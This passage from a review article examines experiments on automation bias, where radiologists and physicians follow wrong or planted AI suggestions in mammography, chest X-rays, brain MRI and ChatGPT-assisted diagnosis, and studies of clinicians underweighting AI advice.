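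Three groups received different amounts of explanation. One saw only the suggestion. Another could also open a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which areas supposedly looked malignant. The third could open the heatmap and a chart of how much features such as the shape and density of a mass had supposedly contributed to the suggestion. A senior radiologist had made up both the heatmaps and the charts. Four further groups had access to all of this. Before they started, one watched a video about the promise of medical AI, one a video about its failings, one a video about both, and one no video.

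The 92 radiologists had an overall accuracy of 64%, while 73% of the suggestions were correct. The radiologists' accuracy was 78% when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations, the videos, nor experience of reading mammograms made a significant difference.

These results are only weak evidence that explanations and warnings are useless. With about 13 people in each of the seven groups, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. The radiologists also looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. They opened the heatmap in 83%, but a heatmap mainly shows where to look, which is little help to a radiologist who has found the right spot and is deciding whether to rate it 3 or 4.

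Readers followed suggestions that were too low more often than suggestions that were too high. They graded too low after 73% of the low suggestions and too high after 58% of the high ones, and they agreed with 79% of the correct suggestions. Averaging the two kinds of error gives an error-tracking score of about 13 points, close to the 11 points in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Readers who rejected a wrong suggestion and gave the correct grade took 89 seconds on average, compared with the usual 79.

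Readers saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in 16% of cases they didn't. Their accuracy in those cases was 61%, compared with 65% when they looked. These cases make a poor unaided baseline because readers chose when to do without the suggestion, and the ones they got right were mostly clearly normal or clearly abnormal. Accuracy on such cases is weak evidence of how readers would have graded the rest without the suggestion.

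Heatmaps seemed to help more in an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with an AI tool, then with the tool and heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the tool's recommendations by one category. When readers saw the recommendation before making their own decision, they followed the altered one in 36% of cases without heatmaps and 18% with them. When they saw it after giving a first answer, they dropped a correct answer for the altered recommendation in 34% of cases without heatmaps and 17% with them.

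The 34% figure is better evidence of influence than anything in Dratsch's results, because each reader's first answer serves as her baseline. It may understate how readily readers gave way, since the total appears to include cases in which the first answer was already wrong and the reader had no correct answer to drop. But it doesn't show whether readers deferred to the suggestion or weighed it as evidence.

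The benefit of the heatmaps is less certain. They always came in the last round, so practice or growing suspicion of the tool could explain part of the improvement. The artificial errors may also have been easier to spot than genuine ones. The researchers changed the category the tool recommended, but the heatmaps came from a real neural network. If they still reflected the network's original reading, they would sometimes have conflicted with the recommendation and given readers a clue that it was wrong. When a network genuinely misreads an image, its heatmap would normally match the misreading.

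The least experienced readers followed 42% of the altered recommendations that came first, and the most experienced followed 30%. There were only two readers at each level, so the difference could reflect the individual readers rather than their experience.

### A commercial tool's own mistakes

In July 2026, Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published *Automation bias in action*, an experiment that used errors a commercial tool had actually made. Ten readers from England's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. They first read the set without AI. Six weeks later they read it again with software from the company Lunit, which outlines suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. The software displayed every area that scored at least 10.

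The researchers chose the cases so that the tool would often be wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the tool missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy cases the tool marked | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

A typical reader therefore caught about ten of the 14 cancers the software missed when reading alone, but only five or six when using the tool. This study has an unaided baseline, taken from the same people reading the same images. Readers could see the cancers, but most passed over some of them when the software did not mark them. These are omission errors, like those Skitka's students made when they missed unannounced events in the flight simulator.

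This result concerns only the cases where the tool failed. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and cancers discovered between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Some of those radiologists may also have deferred to the tool when it missed a cancer, but this would not show in the trial's results if the tool helped them find more cancers than it led them to miss.

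### Why false marks were followed by fewer false alarms

Specificity on healthy breasts rose from 21% to 39% when AI wrongly marked them, although wrong marks would be expected to cause more needless recalls. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' interpretation that readers may dismiss false marks. That would explain why the marks did no harm, but not why readers did better with wrong marks than with none.

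The displayed scores are one possible explanation. AuntMinnie reproduces a normal mammogram on which the software had marked two areas with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly recalled this woman without AI, but only two did with it. The researchers counted the marks as wrong suggestions because they were on a healthy breast. But a reader who is worried about a shadow may be reassured to see that the software rates it only 35 out of 100, and she would then reach the right answer by following the tool.

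The marks could also have reassured readers about the areas the software did not mark. A reader who, working alone, had been concerned about the upper part of the breast may have stopped worrying about it when the software outlined only a spot lower down. If so, the higher specificity and the lower sensitivity have the same cause. Readers would have recalled fewer women when the software gave little or no indication of a problem in the area that had worried them, which helped healthy women but put women with cancer at risk.

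Much the same pattern would appear if readers had become more reluctant to recall any patient in the second round. Across the two groups of 14 cases, the median figures amount to roughly 21 recalls out of 28 without AI and 14 out of 28 with it. Every reader worked without AI first, so any general change between the rounds would look like an effect of the software. Practice or memory of the images could also have raised specificity, but neither would explain the fall in sensitivity.

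The 26 cancers that the tool marked correctly provide a check, because a general reluctance to recall would have lowered sensitivity on them too, whereas reassurance from the software would not. Randomizing the order, as the earlier trial with Alberdi's readers did, would have avoided the problem. A fixed order is a common shortcut. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) also had radiologists read first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it.

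Case selection explains why there was so much room for improvement. A specificity of 21% means that the median reader, working alone, wrongly recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women. In the MASAI trial, specificity was 98.5%. The healthy mammograms that the Lunit software marked were evidently ones that looked suspicious to people too. But selection can't easily explain the rise, because the researchers picked cases by the software's errors. If they had picked cases that readers got wrong in the first round, some improvement in the second would have been likely by chance alone.

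Low scores and missing marks seem the most likely explanation, because they account for both results and fit the one mammogram for which AuntMinnie gives details. A shift between the rounds may also have contributed. Separating the false marks by score would help test this explanation. If low scores reassured readers, needless recalls should have fallen where the software showed a score of 10 or 35 and risen, or at least not fallen, where it showed 80.

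Readers can also check a mark much more easily than they can notice a missing one, because a mark shows them where to look and they can inspect that spot in seconds. To discover that the software has missed something, a reader has to search both breasts as if she had no software, so only a false mark can be a clear mistake in Raz's sense. The suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were harder to dismiss than a mark because each was an overall rating of how suspicious the mammogram was.

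### What eye movements can show

Eye tracking might show whether readers stopped looking or looked and then deferred to the tool. On the cancers the tool missed, the readers in Nottingham made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the healthy cases it wrongly marked, the average pause was 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie reports the shorter pauses for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false marks.

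In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who think that readers missed tumours because they searched less when the software had not highlighted the right area. Pesapane goes further in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism".

That claim is too strong. The rate of fixations fell by about 6%, while the median reader missed nearly half of the cancers she had caught before. The small average change could hide a large one if readers stopped looking at the tumour but looked everywhere else as usual. But it could also occur if readers saw the tumours and decided to trust the software. They might then end the search slightly sooner because they had already made up their minds, and the change in gaze would result from deference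 rather than cause the missed cancers.

Hall also reports that eye movements changed only when the software was wrong. Readers did not know when it was wrong, so they could respond only to what was on the screen, such as an unmarked breast. Their search should then have changed in the same way on healthy breasts that the software had correctly left unmarked, but the set contained only six such breasts, too few to show a change of this size.

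The more telling measurement is where the reader looked in relation to the tumour. If she never looked near it, she missed it in the search. If she looked at it repeatedly but did not recall the woman, the failure came later, in how she interpreted what she saw or how much weight she gave the software. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) already used measures suited to this in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, recording how long each reader took to look at the tumour, how long she spent on it, and what percentage of the breast fell close to any point she fixated.

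In one experiment, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without a tool that scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100. With the tool, they spent more time on the areas containing tumours and looked at less of the breast. They also became better at ranking cancers as more suspicious than healthy cases, by about 4% according to Hall (2025). The experiment found no evidence of a change in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Ranking can improve without a change in sensitivity or specificity because a reader can give a cancer a higher suspicion rating and still make the same decision about whether to recall the woman.

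Searching less of the breast is efficient when the tool has marked the tumour but dangerous when the tumour lies elsewhere. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports the researchers' concern that directing the eyes to marked areas could lead to automation bias. But they did not design the experiment around the tool's errors, so its averages mostly describe readers whom the tool was helping. The Nottingham researchers focused on errors, but their published gaze results describe the search as a whole. Combining the two approaches, by measuring gaze at tumours the tool had missed, would show how often readers failed to look at them.

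Even then, gaze data could more easily rule out that a reader never looked at a tumour than confirm that she deferred to the software. She may have looked at the tumour without noticing it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for small growths in the lungs. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average growth, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. If the reader did notice the tumour, her gaze cannot show whether she weighed the software's failure to flag it or simply deferred to the software.

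Reading times are similarly ambiguous. In the Nottingham experiment, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. They may have relaxed when nothing was marked, but they also had no marks to check.

### Risk estimates from a language model

In an experiment published in October 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists in Turkey written reports of 15 invented patients, so the trainees did not have to search images themselves. The language model ChatGPT-4 Turbo drafted the cases, and two breast radiologists checked and edited them. Each report described what the images showed and gave an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, such as 20%, and a short interpretation.

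Every case had two versions, one with an estimate that matched the experts' view and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The researchers randomly assigned each trainee to one of two sets, so that half the trainees saw the right estimate for a given case and half saw the wrong one. Using the same cases for right and wrong advice solves a problem in Dratsch's design, because it ensures that the cases with wrong advice are no harder than those with right advice.

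| Trainees | Correct next step, right estimate | Correct next step, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (years 1–3) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (years 4–5) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the patient had cancer, early-stage trainees recommended the correct next step 92% of the time when shown a correct estimate and 48% of the time when shown a wrong one. The odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth as high for advanced trainees as for early-stage trainees.

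Trainees read the findings as text, so a wrong estimate could not have led them to overlook a tumour in an image. They could still have skimmed the report, but much of the effect on the early-stage group probably came from how they judged the findings. It is less clear that the effect was deference. The study had no condition without an estimate, so it can't show how much right estimates raised the 77.3% figure or how much wrong ones lowered the 45.3% figure. Early-stage trainees also struggled with the grading itself, putting only 44% of the cancers in BI-RADS category 4 or 5 even when the estimate was right. Because their own judgments were such weak evidence, they would often have followed the estimate even if they had weighed the evidence perfectly.

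The advanced trainees resisted wrong advice far better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, whose accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. Since the trainees were less senior, the difference probably lies in the task. Each wrong estimate they saw was in the wrong risk band for the case, and the findings that contradicted it were written in plain words beside it. A trainee who reads about an irregular mass with spiky edges, and knows what such a mass usually means, can recognise that a 10% risk of cancer is a clear mistake. A radiologist deciding between neighbouring BI-RADS categories has no such obvious contradiction to notice.

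The trainees also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced trainees' median rating was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones. Early-stage trainees' medians were 4 and 3, so they had some sense of which estimates were wrong, but often not enough to stop them from recommending the wrong next step.

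## Wrong suggestions in chest X-rays and brain scans

A radiologist may follow a wrong suggestion because she finds it convincing, or because contradicting it would be hard to defend if the patient came to harm. The mammography experiments could not separate these motives. Experiments with chest X-rays and brain scans come closer to separating them, because researchers varied what would happen to the AI's result, who had supposedly produced it and how much explanation came with it. In this section, a suggestion is wrong if it conflicts with the reference diagnosis, which usually came from biopsies, CT scans or a panel of experts.

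### Keeping the AI's result on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they received a result of "normal" or "abnormal" that they believed came from an AI program, though a researcher had chosen it. The researcher gave wrong results for 12 patients, marking four with cancer as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal.

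The AI's results were the same in all three sessions, but the instructions changed. In one session the radiologists heard that the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file, and in another they heard that the hospital would delete it. In the last session they heard that the hospital would keep the result, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal". One radiologist guessed that the experiment was about the radiologists' behaviour, so the analysis covers only the other five.

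| Session | Cancers missed when AI wrongly said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same cases) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists working alone hardly ever missed these four cancers. When they saw an incorrect "normal" result beside the image, they missed between a fifth and a third of them, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the errors.

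Keeping the result on file raised the rate of needless scans from 80.5% to 86.0%, a statistically significant difference. It also seemed to raise the rate of missed cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. The effect on needless scans is about two decisions out of 40, so the study needs repeating with more radiologists.

The images and the AI's results were identical in both sessions, so if the effect is real, the evidence about the patient cannot be the cause. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer when its results are kept on record. A radiologist who dismisses a recorded warning and misses a cancer leaves proof that she was warned. This is the self-protection described earlier. But radiologists may also have taken the AI less seriously after hearing that the hospital would discard its results. Asking them privately for a probability of cancer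 would have helped separate the two explanations.

Deleting the result removed only about a sixth of the increase in needless scans, so most of the AI's influence did not depend on keeping the result on file. But the experiment probably understates the role of self-protection. Nobody could sue these radiologists, and even when the hospital would supposedly delete the result, the experimenter had just read it aloud to them. They also believed the researchers would compare their performance with their colleagues'.

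Hospitals may keep AI results to establish later who was responsible for a mistake. If the file contains only the AI's result and the radiologist's decision, a radiologist who disagreed with the AI is easier to blame than one who accepted its error. She would have a better defence if the file also recorded what she concluded before seeing the AI's result and why she disagreed with it. The experiment did not test whether this would reduce the pressure to agree.

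The effect of the box is harder to interpret. Radiologists missed fewer of the four cancers in the session with boxes, although those four images had no box because the AI classified them as normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the improvement.

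### The same advice from a human expert

A radiologist may also look less carefully at an X-ray after a respected colleague calls it normal, so researchers need to test the same wrong advice from a person before concluding that it produces deference to a machine when it comes from AI. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

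Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short history and a piece of advice. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each doctor received wrong advice on two randomly chosen cases, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the results.

Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38 points. The label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they made about as many errors either way. A survey of their opinions would have overestimated their resistance to the AI. In a later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing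 X-rays*, doctors rated AI advice as better than human advice. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so it provides no evidence about how doctors respond to wrong advice.

The results suggest that wrong advice misleads doctors largely regardless of its source. Seeing a diagnosis first may lead them to look for features that fit it. If so, training them to distrust computers would leave much of the problem unsolved, and having them read the image before seeing any advice might help more. But the estimates are imprecise, so the label could still have a moderate effect. Gaube and colleagues also didn't test doctors without advice, so the 40-point gap includes the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice.

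About 28% of radiologists got both of their wrong-advice cases wrong, and another 28% got both right. Gaube and colleagues call the first group "susceptible" and the second "critical", but two cases are too few to support this distinction. Radiologists got about half of the wrong-advice cases wrong, so if they had all been equally susceptible, chance alone would have put about a quarter of them in each group. The other doctors got about 62% of these cases wrong, so chance would have led 39% of them to get both wrong and 14% to get both right. The actual figures were close, at 42% and 17%.

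Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas that radiologists know they often overlook. A doctor could discover that the advice was wrong only by searching these areas herself, so the error was not a clear mistake in Raz's sense.

### Explanations that exposed the fault

An explanation could reveal an error by showing that the software had looked in the wrong place. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this idea, led by the computer scientist Sarah Jabbour. In 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' respiratory failure. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024),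 each saw six AI predictions, three of which were systematically biased. HealthDay (2023) reports that they also diagnosed two patients without AI, as a baseline.

The researchers had trained the biased models to rely on irrelevant features. For example, one predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas each model had used. For the biased models, these highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age but not of pneumonia.

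Clinicians working alone were correct about 73% of the time. Normal AI predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not prevent the decline. Based on the figures without heatmaps, a tool with these effects would lower accuracy overall if more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased.

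Heatmaps seemed to help in Pesapane's mammography experiment, perhaps because they sometimes contradicted the altered recommendation. Jabbour's heatmaps agreed with the biased prediction, so clinicians had to realise from the highlighted areas that the prediction was worthless. Jabbour said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. A patch of colour over the collarbone is an obvious warning only to someone who knows the colours show what the model relied on.

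### False aneurysms

Real tools often fail on images that people also find hard. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested 69 physicians and found that they were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, even when they saw no AI prediction. A study of a real tool's errors therefore needs an unaided baseline.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists in Munich examine 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, bulges that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. The radiologists read every scan with and without a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. They used the tool for half of the scans in each session, so practice between sessions should not have favoured either condition. The tool itself had produced false alarms on ten of the scans, mostly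 by mistaking harmless loops or widenings of a vessel for aneurysms.

The table covers only these false alarms. Each group of three radiologists gave 30 ratings.

| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm", alone | With AI | Follow-up MRI recommended, alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

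The false alarms strongly affected the inexperienced readers, trainees with no more than a year in neuroradiology, but had no significant effect on the other two groups. This result about experience is clearer than Dratsch's because all three groups judged the same vessels similarly when they worked alone.

The trainees did not necessarily defer to the tool, though. They recommended many more MRI scans but did not recommend more catheter angiograms, which are invasive and carry a risk of complications. Ordering a harmless scan is reasonable even for someone who only half believes a warning. The trainees also had good reason to consider the tool's advice, since they found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the tool. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the sample was so small that the drop could be due to chance.

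The same trust would be less reasonable in a clinic. Every scan in the experiment contained a mark, and half of the scans had only correct ones. Outside the experiment, about 2% of people have an aneurysm. If a tool detects 95% of aneurysms and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, only about one in six of the people it flags will have an aneurysm. Trainees who learned how much to trust the tool from a set like Kim's would trust its warnings too much.

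The readers' comments support Bernstein's interpretation of the record-keeping effect. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said the doctors who order the scans become uneasy about such findings, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. The breast-imaging trainees studied by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also sometimes acted against their own reading. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still recommended a next step that followed the estimate. They may have been protecting themselves, or they may have thought the estimate contained information that the category did not.

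### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that radiologists give too little weight to AI predictions. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various abnormalities on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists worked with and without predictions from the AI model CheXpert, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The reference diagnosis was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

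CheXpert ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to CheXpert's but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which CheXpert did not have, reduced their error by about 4%.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients both with and without AI. They compared them with an ideal Bayesian, who combines the two sources of evidence as Clara did in the earlier example. Their model is

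log-odds with AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading.

A perfect Bayesian gives full weight to her own reading (*d* = 1) and to the AI's evidence (*b* = 1), but counts only what the AI's evidence adds to her own reading. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88) and the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would have deserved as independent evidence (*b* = 0.26). Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. In two other versions of the model, *b* was 0.25 and 0.53, still far below the weight on the radiologists' own reading.

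The radiologists made a second mistake. The AI's prediction was based on the same X-ray they were reading, and often on the same features they reacted to, so it partly repeated what they had already seen. In the best-fitting model, they ignored this overlap and treated the prediction as independent evidence.

### How underweighted advice can still mislead

Anyone who gives advice some weight will sometimes follow its errors, as Clara did. A radiologist who gives the same software less weight will follow fewer errors but also benefit less when it is right. The planted-error experiments focus on cases where the advice is wrong, so any movement towards it is harmful. Agarwal and colleagues looked at all cases, including the many in which radiologists should have moved further towards the advice.

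Counting the same evidence twice causes additional harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist uses the measured weights of 0.26 and 0.88. In the first case below, the AI's prediction is based on the same ambiguous shadow she noticed, so it adds nothing to what she knows. In the second, the prediction is based on a sign she overlooked, so its evidence is independent of hers.

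| | Same shadow | Overlooked sign |
|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate | 40% | 20% |
| The AI's prediction | 40% | 90% |
| What the evidence supports | 40% | 95% |
| Her estimate after seeing the prediction | 53% | 48% |

In the first case, she treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it reflects only what she already knows. Because the prediction of 40% is well above the usual 10%, she raises her estimate above both her original one and the AI's. She would have reached 80% if she had given the prediction full weight. In the second case, the AI's prediction contains new information, but her estimate rises by only 28 percentage points when it should rise by 75. If she orders tests whenever her estimate exceeds 50%, the AI leads her to test the first patient unnecessarily, and she still fails to test the second.

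The real radiologists showed a similar pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal Bayesian would have lowered them. Uncertain predictions like these made radiologists less accurate, while confident predictions that an abnormality was absent made them more accurate. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been correctly confident that there was no abnormality. These gains and losses cancelled out, so the average effect was close to zero.

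The averages also hide differences between radiologists. The weights varied, and 48% of radiologists improved with AI, so some may have deferred while others gave its advice little weight. The estimates are limited because they rely on a panel's opinion instead of biopsies and assume that the probabilities a radiologist reported captured everything she had in common with the AI.

Because radiologists combined the evidence so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for such a division of labour. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in an RSNA press release (2025).

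### Newer evidence on underweighting

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists, counting more kinds of abnormality. They were 90.1% accurate alone and 90.6% accurate with AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy tended to gain more from the AI. That makes sense, because knowing when to accept advice requires knowing how reliable one's own judgment is. But the association was weaker under some other measures of calibration, and it does not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help.

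Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found another way people can listen to an AI too little on average and still be misled. They asked 377 Americans to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Participants alone were right 61% of the time and the AI was right 76%, yet participants left their estimates unchanged in 79% of cases. In a model like Agarwal's, participants again gave the AI less weight (0.51) than their own view (0.78).

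But when participants did change their estimates, they changed them most if the AI contradicted something they had been confident about. A simple rule fits the data well. Under it, people ignore advice that matches the way they already lean, and otherwise move their estimate a little over halfway to 50%. For example, if a participant puts the probability that someone is over 21 at 5% and the AI answers "more likely over 21", her estimate rises to 30%. Given the AI's record, Bayes' rule would raise it only to about 13%, if the AI's errors were independent of hers. If she had started at 60%, the same answer should have raised her estimate to about 80%, but under the simple rule it would not have changed. The participants were not experts, but if radiologists behave this way, a wrong suggestion will affect them most when they are confidently right.

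In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, but slightly more than half of those switches (38) replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). That rate understates how readily the experts accepted wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI agreed with them or was right.

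Radiologists' use of AI may also change as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool deserved more weight, or they may have stopped checking as their monthly workload nearly doubled. If they had learned to use it well, they should mainly have rejected fewer correct flags, whereas if they had begun to defer, they should also have accepted more false ones.

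## Wrong suggestions in written diagnosis and risk estimates

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis, the findings for and against it and recommended tests, rather than just a mark on an image. Its prose reads much the same whether or not the diagnosis is right. Sánchez considers it plausible that such confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. A risk score is a bare number, so its users have no reasoning to check. In this section, a written suggestion is wrong if it conflicts with the accepted diagnosis for the case. A risk estimate or label is wrong if researchers altered it or if it does not match what happened to the people concerned.

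### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In the summer of 2025, a team led by Ihsan Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. For each case they could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, consult ordinary medical resources, or both. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

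Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in NEJM AI, reported the following results.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
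| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that allows for other differences between the groups. With only 22 doctors in each group, one could easily have ended up with stronger doctors by chance. The adjustment widens the gap by 2.4 points, which implies that the group with flawed advice would have scored slightly higher than the other group if both had received the same advice. The choice between the two figures matters little, because the margin of error on the adjusted gap runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, a range much wider than the difference between them.

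Both figures understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

Some doctors never saw the errors. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If those doctors opened every recommendation and the rest opened none, the whole effect came from them, and wrong advice lowered their scores on flawed cases by about 40 points.

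Letting doctors choose whether to see the recommendation makes the experiment more like ordinary practice, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. A doctor who opens the recommendation only when she is stuck has little evidence of her own, so she has good reason to defer to it. A doctor who opens it before reading the case may never form her own view. Comparing doctors who read the advice with those who did not would not separate these habits from differences in skill, because only the available advice was assigned at random, and the doctors chose whether to read it.

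The number of points also depends on the scoring. The plan in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), dated before the trial began, awarded at most two points for the most likely diagnosis. The later record on MedPath awards up to 18 for it and at most one for any other item. The heavier weight may suit a test of whether doctors reach the right diagnosis, but the main score then largely repeats the second row of the table.

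Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show how doctors would have scored without it. If doctors with flawed advice averaged 84.9% on their three sound cases, they averaged about 62% on the other three. In an earlier trial by Qazi's team, described on the website of the university LUMS, doctors scored 43% with conventional online resources and 71% with GPT-4o. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a much smaller difference, 74% without a language model and 76% with one. If 43% were the baseline, a score of 62% would mean that even flawed advice helped, perhaps because the rest of the recommendation was useful, whereas a baseline of 74% would mean that the errors lowered scores considerably. The cases and scoring differed between trials, so neither figure can replace a control group working on the same six cases without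 ChatGPT.

### Would a colleague's error do the same?

The diagnosis researchers Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that the result resembles a known effect, in which inaccurate information misleads doctors whatever its source. A referral letter with the wrong diagnosis might have lowered the scores just as much. In that case the trial would have measured how doctors respond to bad information in general, rather than an effect specific to automation.

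One more control group would settle this objection. Its members would read the same flawed recommendations, word for word, attributed to an experienced physician. The objection would be right if their scores fell as far as those of doctors who thought the advice came from ChatGPT. A smaller drop would mean that doctors give ChatGPT special credit.

Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians give more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than from a person. The radiologists studied by Gaube and colleagues made about as many errors under either label. But in Bruun, White and colleagues' *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than from another clinician. They were judging from written descriptions whether patients with advanced cancer were about to die. The effect of the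 label could depend on the task, since doctors may reasonably expect an algorithm to be better at estimating survival odds than at reading an X-ray.

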